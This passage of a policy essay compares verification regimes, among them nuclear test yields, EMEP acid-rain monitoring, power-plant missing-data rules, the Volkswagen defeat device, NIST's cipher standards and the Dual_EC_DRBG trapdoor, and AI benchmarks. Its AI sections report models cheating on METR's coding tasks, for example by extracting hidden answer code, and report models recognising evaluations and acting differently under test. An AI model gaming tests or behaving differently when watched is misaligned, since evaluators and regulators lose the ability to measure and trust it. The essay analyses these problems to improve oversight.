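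The two governments could have avoided much of this by publishing the estimator, the whole method of turning recordings into yields. Sykes, who helped negotiate the treaty, told Columbia University that in 1974 two people controlled virtually all the information on estimating Soviet yields, and that both seemed determined to prevent a complete ban. Secrecy probably hindered American critics more than it hindered Moscow. The usual reason for it is that a cheat could exploit the method, but the Soviets already knew the true yields of their own tests and could look up the magnitudes in public bulletins.

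The two parties should also have calibrated the method together when they signed the treaty, rather than waiting for ratification. Each would need to check the other's calibration explosions independently and repeat the calibration wherever the rock changed. Combining several kinds of seismic wave would then reduce the random error. If three independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of two, combining them reduces the factor to about 1.5. Combining them does not reduce a bias that all three share, so calibration has to come first.

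Finally, they needed to agree on what rates of false accusations and missed violations they would tolerate. The Air Force panel made this choice in 1977 without saying so. It wanted to avoid missing violations, a reasonable aim for a government, but it did so by shrinking the bias correction. This hid a policy choice inside the resulting yield measurements, much as in the curves in Wagner's formaldehyde example. If the panel had published its best estimate of the bias, officials could have set a lower cutoff for accusations and defended that openly.

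A government that wants to accuse a rival can ignore agreed error rates. Van der Vink and Paine say the dispute arose largely because the agencies that judged whether test limits were verifiable also opposed further limits, and a formula would not change that. But an official who departs from a published rule has to explain why, which no one had to do in 1984.

### The same problem in an AI evaluation

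An AI rule that applies above some level of capability will need the same preparation. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

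The model often cheated, by which METR means that it exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies the task forbade. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
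| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

If a law required extra safeguards for models above 50 hours, this model would be exempt under the standard rule and covered under the other two. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, whereas the argument over Soviet bias concerned a factor of less than four.

None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting those attempts as failures may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

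METR handled the choice more openly than the Air Force did. It had a standard rule, also published the results under the alternatives, and said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but a regulator couldn't reproduce it from the time-horizon data.

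To calibrate such a test, METR could fix the bugs the model exploited, run the same tasks again and see how many it completes without cheating. A regulator and the developer could agree beforehand on the scoring rule and on how wide an interval would make a result unusable. They would have to repeat the calibration often. METR thinks that cheating rates depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks as well as on the model, whereas the mantle under Kazakhstan is much the same from one nuclear test to the next.

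## Measuring parties that have reason to cheat

Seismologists could measure Soviet nuclear tests from Norway with their own instruments. Environmental regulators rarely have that advantage. They often depend on figures the polluter supplies, or on a test the polluter knows about in advance, and a polluter that cheats may save a lot of money.

### Checking national reports against the air

In 1968, the Swedish scientist Svante Odén showed that acid rain was spreading across Scandinavia and blamed sulphur from distant sources. Eleven European countries began measuring the problem together in 1972, and a treaty on cross-border air pollution followed in 1979. *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime* (Di Primio, 1996) describes how the treaty's monitoring programme, EMEP, combines three kinds of evidence.

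Governments reported their emissions, which they mostly calculated rather than measured. For example, an official might multiply the tonnes of coal that power plants burned by the sulphur dioxide released per tonne. Separately, about 100 stations sampled the air and rain. EMEP's modelers then used the reported emissions and the actual weather to calculate how much pollution should have reached each station. If the calculated and measured amounts did not match, something was wrong with the reports, the measurements or the model.

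In an early comparison covering two years at 40 stations, the measured sulphur dioxide concentration averaged 4.77 micrograms of sulphur per cubic meter, and the model's calculated average was 4.73. The two agreed less closely at individual stations, with a correlation of 0.82. In a later comparison for nitrogen dioxide, the model's figures were too low by a factor of 1.7.

These checks are too coarse to catch a modest lie. If a country supplies a fifth of the sulphur that lands on its neighbor and underreports its emissions by 10 percent, the neighbor will receive only about 2 percent more than the model predicts. Changes in the weather can alter a year's readings by more than that. National laboratories also ran the stations, so a government could in principle have falsified both its report and its measurements. EMEP compared the laboratories' chemical analyses to find systematic errors,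 but it had no stations of its own.

The first sulphur protocol, signed in 1985, gave governments another way to cheat. It required a 30 percent cut from 1980 levels by 1993, so a country could make the target easier to meet by exaggerating its 1980 emissions. If the true figure was 100 and the country reported 110, it could comply by cutting to 77, a real reduction of only 23 percent. Most countries later revised their 1980 figures, some substantially, but Di Primio saw no serious reason to suspect deceit and mostly blamed weak infrastructure.

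By the official figures, every member of the protocol beat the target, and Europe's emissions fell by 46 percent between 1980 and 1993. Rain also slowly became less acidic, which supports the general trend but not any one country's figure. Only half of the protocol's 20 European members had reported for every year. EMEP improved the reports by developing common methods and exposing gaps, but as of 1996 nobody had used it to verify compliance. It now has around 130 stations in 30 countries, according to the Swiss environment office (FOEN) page *European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*.

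### From shared data to a shared bargain

The equations in EMEP's model are linear, so modelers could also calculate how much each country contributed to the sulphur landing in a given place and add the contributions together. This produced a table of who polluted whom, which governments accepted as a guide for negotiations.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, built a model called RAINS that combined this kind of information with the costs of cutting emissions and the sensitivity of ecosystems. IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation* reports that negotiators of the second sulphur protocol, signed in 1994, used it extensively in "optimization mode". In simplified form, the model looks for the cheapest set of national emissions that meets a limit everywhere:

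minimize Σᵢ Cᵢ(Eᵢ), subject to Σᵢ TᵢⱼEᵢ + Bⱼ ≤ Lⱼ for every place j

Eᵢ is country i's emissions, and Cᵢ is the cost of cutting emissions to that level. Tᵢⱼ is the fraction of those emissions that lands in place j, Bⱼ is sulphur from other sources, and Lⱼ is the limit for that place. Negotiators based the limits on "critical loads", the most pollution an ecosystem can absorb without long-term damage. A country upwind of sensitive lakes therefore had to cut more than a country whose sulphur fell into the sea, whereas the 1985 protocol had treated them alike.

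IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that no major environmental negotiation had previously put a computer model at its center. IIASA is praising its own work, but the 1994 protocol does set different ceilings for different countries. A government could still gain by exaggerating its costs, but negotiators who used the same model could see how changing one country's figures affected the other countries' ceilings.

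### Making missing data expensive

Di Primio concluded that nobody could be sure reported emissions were accurate without continuously measuring every source. The United States does something close to this for large power plants. A coal plant in the country's acid rain program needs an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, and instruments in the smokestack record its concentration every hour.

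The plant owns and operates these instruments, so the rules require regular checks. Operators test the instruments each day with gas of a known concentration. A testing team also measures the stack gas independently, usually once or twice a year, while the plant's monitor is running. If the monitor reads systematically low, the plant must scale up its figures.

A dishonest operator might still switch the monitor off when emissions are high. To counter this, the US federal regulation *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* (eCFR) prescribes the number a plant must enter for each missing hour. These numbers become less favorable to the plant as gaps grow longer and more frequent.

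For example, suppose a plant steadily emits 200 parts per million, which for a plant its size is one ton an hour. Over its last 720 hours of good data, the 90th percentile was 260 parts per million, the 95th was 300, and the highest reading was 400. The most it could emit is 1,500 parts per million. Its monitor then fails for 40 hours, during which the plant really emits 40 tons.

| Share of past hours with good data | Value for a short gap | Value for a longer gap | Tons counted for this 40-hour gap |
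|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Average of the hours before and after (up to 24 hours) | 90th percentile | 52 |
| 90% to 95% | Average of the hours before and after (up to 8 hours) | 95th percentile | 60 |
| 80% to 90% | Highest reading | Highest reading | 80 |
| Below 80% | Highest possible concentration | Highest possible concentration | 300 |

For a plant in the top row, a 24-hour gap adds 24 tons to the record and a 25-hour gap adds 32.5, so the manager has good reason to get the monitor repaired within 24 hours. FindLaw's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* also requires plants to recalculate the share of good data every hour during a gap. A plant that runs all year and starts at 98 percent will drop out of the top row after about 11 days without data.

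The rule is lenient about short gaps because instruments break down. An operator could exploit this by turning off the monitor for less than a day, along with the scrubber that removes sulphur from the smoke. A related provision therefore requires plants with scrubbers to keep records showing that the scrubbers were working. Plants that can't show this must generally report the highest possible concentration.

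The rule's main strength is that the regulator doesn't need to prove why data are missing. It automatically penalizes a power plant for missing data, whether the operator was dishonest or unlucky. By contrast, when China allegedly blocked data from nuclear monitoring stations, the US State Department could only call it suspicious. The rule doesn't address records that are complete but false.

### The car that could recognize its test

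Volkswagen passed US emissions tests for years with software that detected when a car was being tested. To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets emission limits in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers at prescribed speeds. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's finding that the software recognized the test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the cars turned their emission controls fully on only during the test, and in normal driving emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

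The researchers who exposed this were looking for clean diesels, not fraud. Diesel cars in Europe emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research nonprofit, wanted to show European lawmakers that cleaner diesels were feasible. It expected to find them in the United States, where emissions limits were stricter. It hired a team at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016); the team had proposed about $194,000.

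Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit, and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third mostly met it, except on hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. On a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State, the second car averaged six times the limit.

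California's air regulator ran the two dirtiest cars through the official test in its own laboratory, and both passed easily. The worse one emitted 0.022 grams per kilometer, about half the limit. The original report didn't name any manufacturer or allege cheating, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that both cars were Volkswagens.

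Hills, traffic and hard acceleration all raise emissions, so some difference between road and laboratory results is normal, but a factor of 35 needed another explanation. Daniel Carder, one of the researchers, told WVU Today in *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a factor of 3 or 4 wouldn't have surprised him.

An outside laboratory found the problem largely because nobody else was required to look for it. The United States had no on-road emission standard for passenger cars, so a regulator who followed the official procedure would see only the behavior Volkswagen had designed for that procedure. The university had portable equipment, no cars to sell and a client with a different question. Road measurements alone might have suggested only that these were more diesels with high emissions, so the team also needed results from the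 regulator's laboratory showing that the same cars passed there.

The researchers couldn't make Volkswagen explain the difference. The company announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, but California's regulators tested repaired cars and found that they still exceeded the limit. Volkswagen's engineers admitted using a "defeat device" only on 3 September 2015, according to a timeline from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019). By then, regulators were refusing to approve the company's diesels for the following year, which a university has no power to do.

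That same month, the EPA told manufacturers in a letter (reproduced in The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement*, 2015) that it would add tests designed to find defeat devices. The agency wouldn't disclose the new tests beforehand. Europe went further and made a road test with portable instruments part of the approval of new models from 2017, although it initially let them emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. European officials had started this reform before the scandal, and ICCT (2014) describes a European Commission working group already preparing on-road tests.

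### Who holds the instrument

| Case | Who operates the instrument | How a party could cheat | What makes cheating harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMEP | National laboratories | Misreport emissions or falsify its own stations' data | Other countries' stations and a shared model |
| US power plants | The plant | Switch off or misadjust the monitor | Independent accuracy tests and costly substitute data |
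| Diesel cars before 2015 | Manufacturers and regulators, using a published test | Behave differently during the test | Outsiders measuring on the road |

The power plant case shows that regulators can let a polluter run the monitoring instrument, provided that others test it and gaps in the data cost the polluter money. California's regulators ran the instruments themselves when they tested the Volkswagens in their own laboratory, but the software still deceived them. The cars' ability to detect a test mattered more than who ran the instruments.

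### AI models that recognize a test

Many AI models can now do this too, an ability that researchers call "evaluation awareness". Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the most capable models can often recognize an evaluation. Smaller models can too. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 openly available models and found that the ability depended mainly on training to follow instructions, not on size. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

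Volkswagen's engineers had to deliberately write software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran. An AI model can learn to do the same with tests as a by-product of training, so its developer may be as unaware of the problem as the regulator. If the model does better in tests than in use, the developer also has less reason to investigate.

A model that recognizes a test distorts the result only if it then acts differently, and recent measurements disagree about the direction of the change. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in about a third of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. The previous version cheated about half the time either way. The author calls this quick experiment,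 which used only one task, very tentative.

OpenAI found the opposite when it compared six of its models. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models obeyed warnings 10 to 37 percentage points less often in a safety test than in roughly similar real use. In the test, their written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in more than half of cases. In some attempts, the models mistook it for a test of whether they would resist malicious instructions, and they obeyed the warnings much less often than when they guessed the purpose correctly.

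Seismologists can subtract a known bias at a test site, but AI testers can't yet correct for a model recognizing a test, because the error may go either way and depends on what the model infers about the test. Developers don't always report the effect. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic found that recognizing a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models, but said little about how the behavior changed. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic also concedes its models may recognize tests more often than its researchers can detect.

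On-road testing is the only one of the three remedies with a working AI equivalent. EMEP's cross-check depends on sulphur landing where another country can measure it, and a model's behavior leaves no comparable trace abroad. A regulator could copy the missing-data rule by accepting a few unusable test results and counting any more against the developer. The developer would then want to prevent the kind of cheating that left METR without a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rule wouldn't help when a model recognizes a test and behaves well, because the record would look complete.

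Comparing a model's behavior in safety tests and real use, as OpenAI did, is like driving the car on a road. Developers can also replay real conversations as tests, but OpenAI warns that a model may detect inconsistencies in the simulated responses from its tools. Records of real use avoid this problem, but the company holds them. OpenAI chose which records to compare and what to publish, whereas West Virginia University needed only a car. It is worth having outside evaluators buy access to a model and give it ordinary work, but they can't see how it behaves for other customers or inside the company. To repeat OpenAI's study independently, they would need the right to draw their own sample from its records.

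## Setting the measurement methods and standards

Even if outside evaluators had a right to sample OpenAI's records, they would need a scoring method that both the company and a regulator accepted. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does much of the work of getting competitors to agree on a method, but it has no power to penalize anyone who doesn't use that method.

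### Influence without regulatory power

Congress founded the agency in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. One of its oldest services is selling reference materials, samples whose composition it has measured carefully. A hospital laboratory, for example, can buy frozen human serum with a known amount of cholesterol and run it through its own machine. If the machine gives a different figure, the laboratory learns that its patients' results are probably wrong too, and by roughly how much.

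NIST's written standards spread differently, through federal purchasing. A 2002 law made the agency responsible for security standards on federal computer systems, apart from national security systems. NIST reports that American industry and other countries have widely adopted these standards. Federal agencies have to follow them, so companies that want government customers build them into their products. Selling everyone the same product is usually cheaper, so a bank in Belgium may use a standard that no law requires it to follow. This only works while buyers trust NIST. If they stopped, companies might need separate products for the government, and agencies would lose access to ordinary commercial software.

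The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use technical standards from private, voluntary bodies wherever this is lawful and practical, and to explain any exceptions. In these bodies, companies, researchers and officials negotiate a text until hardly anyone objects. NIST staff coordinate the policy and sit on many of the committees. Sometimes NIST runs the process itself, and sometimes it is one participant among many. It has done both in encryption, where its best-known success and its worst failure came about five years apart.

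### An open competition for a cipher

By 1997, the government's Data Encryption Standard was 20 years old and its 56-bit key was too short. A key is a secret number, and an attacker can always try every possible one. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible values. In 1998, a purpose-built machine found a key in less than three days.

Many people had distrusted this standard from the start because the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications but also breaks into other people's, had influenced its design. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, recounts that the NSA pressed for a shorter key and that the final standard included unexplained changes to the cipher's internal tables. Years later, academic researchers discovered an attack that the changes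 had been protecting against. The NSA had strengthened the tables and weakened the key, but outsiders couldn't tell which change had improved security.

NIST chose the replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in public. It invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher, accepted 15 candidates in 1998, published them all and asked people to break them. Many of the best codebreakers outside government had designed candidates, so they had a reason to attack the others. Cryptographers broke Deutsche Telekom's entry, MAGENTA, at the same conference where its designers presented it.

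After a conference and a round of written comments, NIST selected five finalists in 1999: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. The NSA studied how the finalists performed in hardware for the next round. NIST published the report in May 2000, while the contest was still open, so other people could check it.

Ciphers like these scramble a message in repeated rounds, and cryptographers estimate the safety margin by attacking versions with fewer rounds. By late 2000, published attacks had reached 7 of Rijndael's 10 rounds (for the shortest key) but only 9 of Serpent's 32. Serpent therefore appeared to have the larger margin, but Rijndael was much faster on many machines. NIST judged that all five were secure enough and picked Rijndael, a Belgian design. Weighing speed against safety margin is partly a policy choice, but NIST published its reasons alongside the research results, so anyone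 who preferred Serpent could see what the agency had given up.

Rijndael became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in December 2001 after a competition that took nearly five years, and nobody has since published a practical attack on the full cipher. The competition had an advantage over most standards work because a successful attack on a cipher is easy to verify, regardless of who found it or why.

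### A standard with a possible trapdoor

Computers need random numbers to make cryptographic keys. They usually start with a short random seed and use an algorithm to expand it into a long stream of bits. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST published a guide that recommended four such algorithms, and one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a type of curve called an elliptic curve. There is a way to multiply a point by a whole number to get another point on the curve. Doing this is quick, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, s, and at each step it calculates:

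- output = x(s·Q), with the first 16 bits removed
- next secret number = x(s·P)

Here x(…) means the horizontal coordinate of a point. Now suppose that the person who chose P and Q knows a number d such that P = d·Q. She sees one output, tries all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recovers the point s·Q. Then she multiplies it by d:

d·(s·Q) = s·(d·Q) = s·P

This gives her the next secret number, which lets her predict everything the generator produces from then on. Nobody else can feasibly calculate d, so outsiders can't exploit the trapdoor. They also can't prove that anyone knows d, including the NSA, which supplied P and Q.

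NIST had plenty of warning about Dual_EC_DRBG, which first appeared in a draft standard from X9, an industry committee for financial services. Members of that committee discussed the possible trapdoor in 2005. In 2006, researchers showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, which is a serious defect in a source of random numbers. NIST could have fixed the bias by discarding more bits of each output. This would also have made the trapdoor impractical, because an attacker would have had to guess far more missing bits. The NSA asserted that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this.

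In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, explained the trapdoor publicly, and the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote about it in Wired. NIST replied that it had no evidence anyone knew the secret numbers and no plans to withdraw the algorithm. NIST's guide included a procedure for generating different points, but it recommended the NSA's, and companies had to include those to get their implementation certified by NIST's validation program. Over 50 certified products included the algorithm, and some versions of a software library from the security company RSA used it by default.

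In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an agency program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator, and the following April it removed the algorithm from its draft revision of the guide to such generators. Nobody has publicly shown that the NSA knew d, the secret value that would let it predict the algorithm's output. But Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the outside reviewers, thought it "highly likely" that the agency had created a trapdoor.

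### What the reviewers found and what NIST changed

Seven outside experts examined the affair in the spring of 2014. Felten concluded that NIST had honestly believed there was no trapdoor but had deferred to the NSA when it should have used its own judgment. NIST had no expert on elliptic curves then, and its staff were short of time and concentrated on the algorithms they understood.

NIST staff told the reviewers that they had asked themselves whether the algorithm had a trapdoor, when they should have asked whether to recommend an algorithm that could have one. They could not answer the first question without knowing what the NSA knew, but they could have answered the second using only the mathematics that Shumow and Ferguson had explained in public. NIST could also have removed the doubt by generating new points at random in front of witnesses.

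Felten also blamed the standard's path through the X9 committee. Such committees work by compromise, and he observed that they often accept a proposal that seems harmless and has one strong-willed supporter. NIST then adopted too much of the committee's text without checking it. Some companies had already built products from the draft, which became an argument against changing it. Even when a law encourages agencies to use committee standards, therefore, they still need to employ people who can tell when the committee is wrong.

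The reviewers had less than two months and incomplete records. The NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before release, and sent nobody to the reviewers' main meeting. But NIST was unusually frank with them, and there is little dispute about what its staff did.

In response, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law prevented it. It set out a seven-step life cycle for each standard, with regular reviews and a procedure for retiring old standards, and said it would use open competitions where experts hadn't yet agreed on an approach. People could appeal if they thought NIST hadn't followed its procedures, but not merely because they disagreed with the result. NIST also directed another $6 million to cryptography and related security work and began revising its agreement with the NSA.

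NIST didn't accept all of the reviewers' recommendations. Felten had recommended replacing a set of elliptic curves used for digital signatures, because the NSA had chosen the random-looking numbers from which NIST derived them. NIST answered that it knew of no attack on the curves and opened a consultation. This was uncomfortably similar to its reply to Schneier, but the case for keeping the curves was stronger. The NSA could have built a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG just by picking Q and multiplying. To exploit the curves, it would have needed to know of a large class of weak curves that no outside mathematician had found, and then try numbers until one produced a weak curve.

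### Testing the same products again and again

NIST has had to test face-recognition software continuously because the software changes every few months, whereas a cipher chosen through a competition may stay in use for decades.

Since 2017, developers have been able to submit their software whenever they have a new version, subject to a limit on how often. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers have never seen. Many of the photographs come from government files, such as visa applications and police mugshots. The results appear on a public website under each company's name.

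Face-recognition software can wrongly match two people or fail to match two pictures of the same person. A developer can easily reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, so NIST holds the rate of false matches fixed and compares how many true matches each product misses. In its 2018 tests, the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches through more than 26 million photographs, down from 4 percent in 2014. A 2019 study of 189 algorithms found that many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

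NIST doesn't decide what error rate is acceptable at a border or in a police station. Vendors still take part in its face recognition tests because customers look at the rankings. The tests have less influence on vendors where customers don't care about the rankings. Good results on visa photographs also don't guarantee good results on blurry security footage.

AI testers could copy most of this design, but probably not the part where the developer hands over its product. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model is unlikely to give away a copy. Testers usually have to send their questions to the company's servers, where the company could keep them and train its next model on them. A testing agreement therefore needs to forbid this and give the testers some way to check that the company complies.

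### A benchmark that nobody had to maintain

SWE-bench is a set of real bugs in open-source software. A model tries to fix each bug, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Some of the original problems turned out to be unfair or badly specified, so in 2024 OpenAI had programmers review them and released 500 that passed the review, under the name SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then used scores on this version to advertise their models.

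In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which it chose because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, or about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the expected answers might score only about 84 percent. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a higher score could partly reflect memorization. OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

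Experts had reviewed the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but no independent body was responsible for reviewing them again once models improved. While models were failing most problems, a few dozen bad ones made little difference to the rankings. By 2026, the bad problems were a large share of those the best models still failed, so they had much more influence on which model appeared to be ahead. If a legislature had written a score on the benchmark into a rule in 2024, it would have had to amend the rule or enforce a score that no longer measured what the rule intended. NIST's life cycle for cryptographic standards, with its scheduled reviews and withdrawals, would suit a benchmark well, though the reviews would need to happen every few months.

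Scale produced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, with the US government's AI testing center and kept the questions private so that models couldn't train on them. FedScoop reports that the benchmark has 600 questions, which experts selected and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The best of roughly 30 models answered about 67 percent correctly. Models answered most questions even when they recognized that the information could be misused.

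Secrecy protects the questions but also prevents outsiders from finding bad ones. AES candidates lost because outsiders found flaws in them, and SWE-bench Verified's faults could be found because outsiders could inspect its questions. The government could partly solve this problem by letting independent chemists inspect the hidden questions under a confidentiality agreement, and by publishing old questions as it replaces them. It should pick the chemists itself, since Scale also sells data and testing services to AI developers.

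### How a private standard gets legal force

In the European Union, standards written by private bodies can have legal consequences that NIST's reference materials don't. EU toy law, for example, bans choking hazards in toys for small children but leaves the details to a standard, which forbids any part that fits inside a small cylinder of specified dimensions.

The European Commission asks a standards body, usually CEN or CENELEC, whose members are national standards organizations, to write a "harmonised standard". If the Commission is satisfied with the result, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities must assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer may use another method, but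 then it has to prove that the method is good enough. Most companies find it cheaper and safer to follow the standard.

The AI Act uses the same system for "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on topics including risk management, accuracy and human oversight, but they missed the April 2025 deadline. One reason is that the work began a year before the Act was final, so the committee was drafting details for a changing text. It also couldn't simply adopt existing international standards, because those mostly help an organization manage risks to itself, while the Act is about risks to other people's health, safety and rights. Standards committees usually write down what good engineers already do, but there was little settled practice for, say, testing whether hiring software is fair.

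*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that even a finished standard may quickly go out of date, and that the two main international standards bodies typically revise theirs every five years. In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Like the EU, negotiators in Geneva in 1958 planned a rule around measurements that nobody could yet make, but the EU had already passed its law.

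### Whether large companies control the committees

Standards committees meet for years, and a large company can pay several people to attend, while a charity or a small firm often can't afford to send anyone. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. Many standards also cost money to read, which makes them harder for outsiders to criticize.

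Keeping companies off standards committees would be a mistake, since they employ many of the people who know how the systems work. A company majority also isn't always the problem. In the Dual_EC_DRBG case, a government agency did the most harm, and it succeeded because nobody else in NIST's process understood the mathematics well enough to resist. Funding independent experts would therefore do more good than limiting companies' seats. The EU already subsidizes a few consumer groups and trade unions to take part.

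A public agency can also write the first draft of a standard, which usually has a lot of influence on the final version. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* says a NIST task group plans to develop "zero drafts" of AI testing standards with outside groups and then submit them to private standards bodies. This could give more people a say before the companies' committees take over. But the task group belongs to a consortium of about 280 organizations, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST hasn't published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST promised much more openness than this for cryptography after 2014.

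The objection is most convincing where a committee has to decide how much harm to accept. Engineers from competing companies can reasonably agree on how to measure a hiring program's error rates for women and men, but legislators should decide how large a difference between those rates is acceptable. That decision would be hard, which is probably part of the reason they left so much to the standards.

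### The American institute under three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and renegotiated the earlier ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. By 12 October, the center had its present name, CAISSI.

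The center's mandate is broad for a body with $10 million a year. According to NIST, it has to evaluate models, develop guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. It also has to examine foreign models for backdoors, defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards.

The last two tasks fit badly with measurement. When the center assesses a Chinese model, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026, a reader in Brazil knows that the assessor is also supposed to help American companies win. The assessment may be correct, but the center could make it more persuasive by publishing its scoring rules, the model's answers and, where safe, its test questions, so that laboratories in other countries could repeat the work.

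The US center for AI safety has been publishing less. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) reports that members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped releasing its reports on AI systems. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. The administration also planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

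If the center's small staff loses experienced people, it will find it harder to disagree with the intelligence agencies and companies it works with. NIST had the same weakness in 2006, but it had published the algorithm, so two researchers at Microsoft could find its flaw.

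## Choosing expert advisers and keeping them independent

In 2006, NIST had nobody who understood elliptic curves, but an agency that lacks expertise can temporarily bring in outside experts. The EPA uses dozens at a time, many of them professors, to check the science behind its rules. They cost very little; Environmental Protection Network (2019), a group of former EPA staff, put their pay at about $55 an hour.

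The agency's head, the administrator, is a political appointee who chooses these advisers. Since 2017, each new administration has removed advisers its predecessor chose.

### What the law requires

A 1978 law required the EPA to set up a Science Advisory Board. The U.S. Code's *Science Advisory Board* section requires at least nine members, each qualified by education, training and experience to evaluate the evidence. When the EPA sends a proposed rule to other agencies for formal comment, it must also give the board the proposal and the science behind it. The board may then say whether the science is adequate. Certain committees of Congress can also ask for the board's advice, and the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) Science Advisory Board (SAB)* (2025) explains that they don't need the administrator's permission. The EPA doesn't have to follow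 the board's advice.

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee is smaller and more powerful. The Clean Air Act gives it seven seats, with at least one each for a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. Every five years, the committee must review the evidence on common air pollutants and recommend any changes to the national limits. If an EPA proposal differs in an important way from the committee's advice, the Act requires the agency to explain why.

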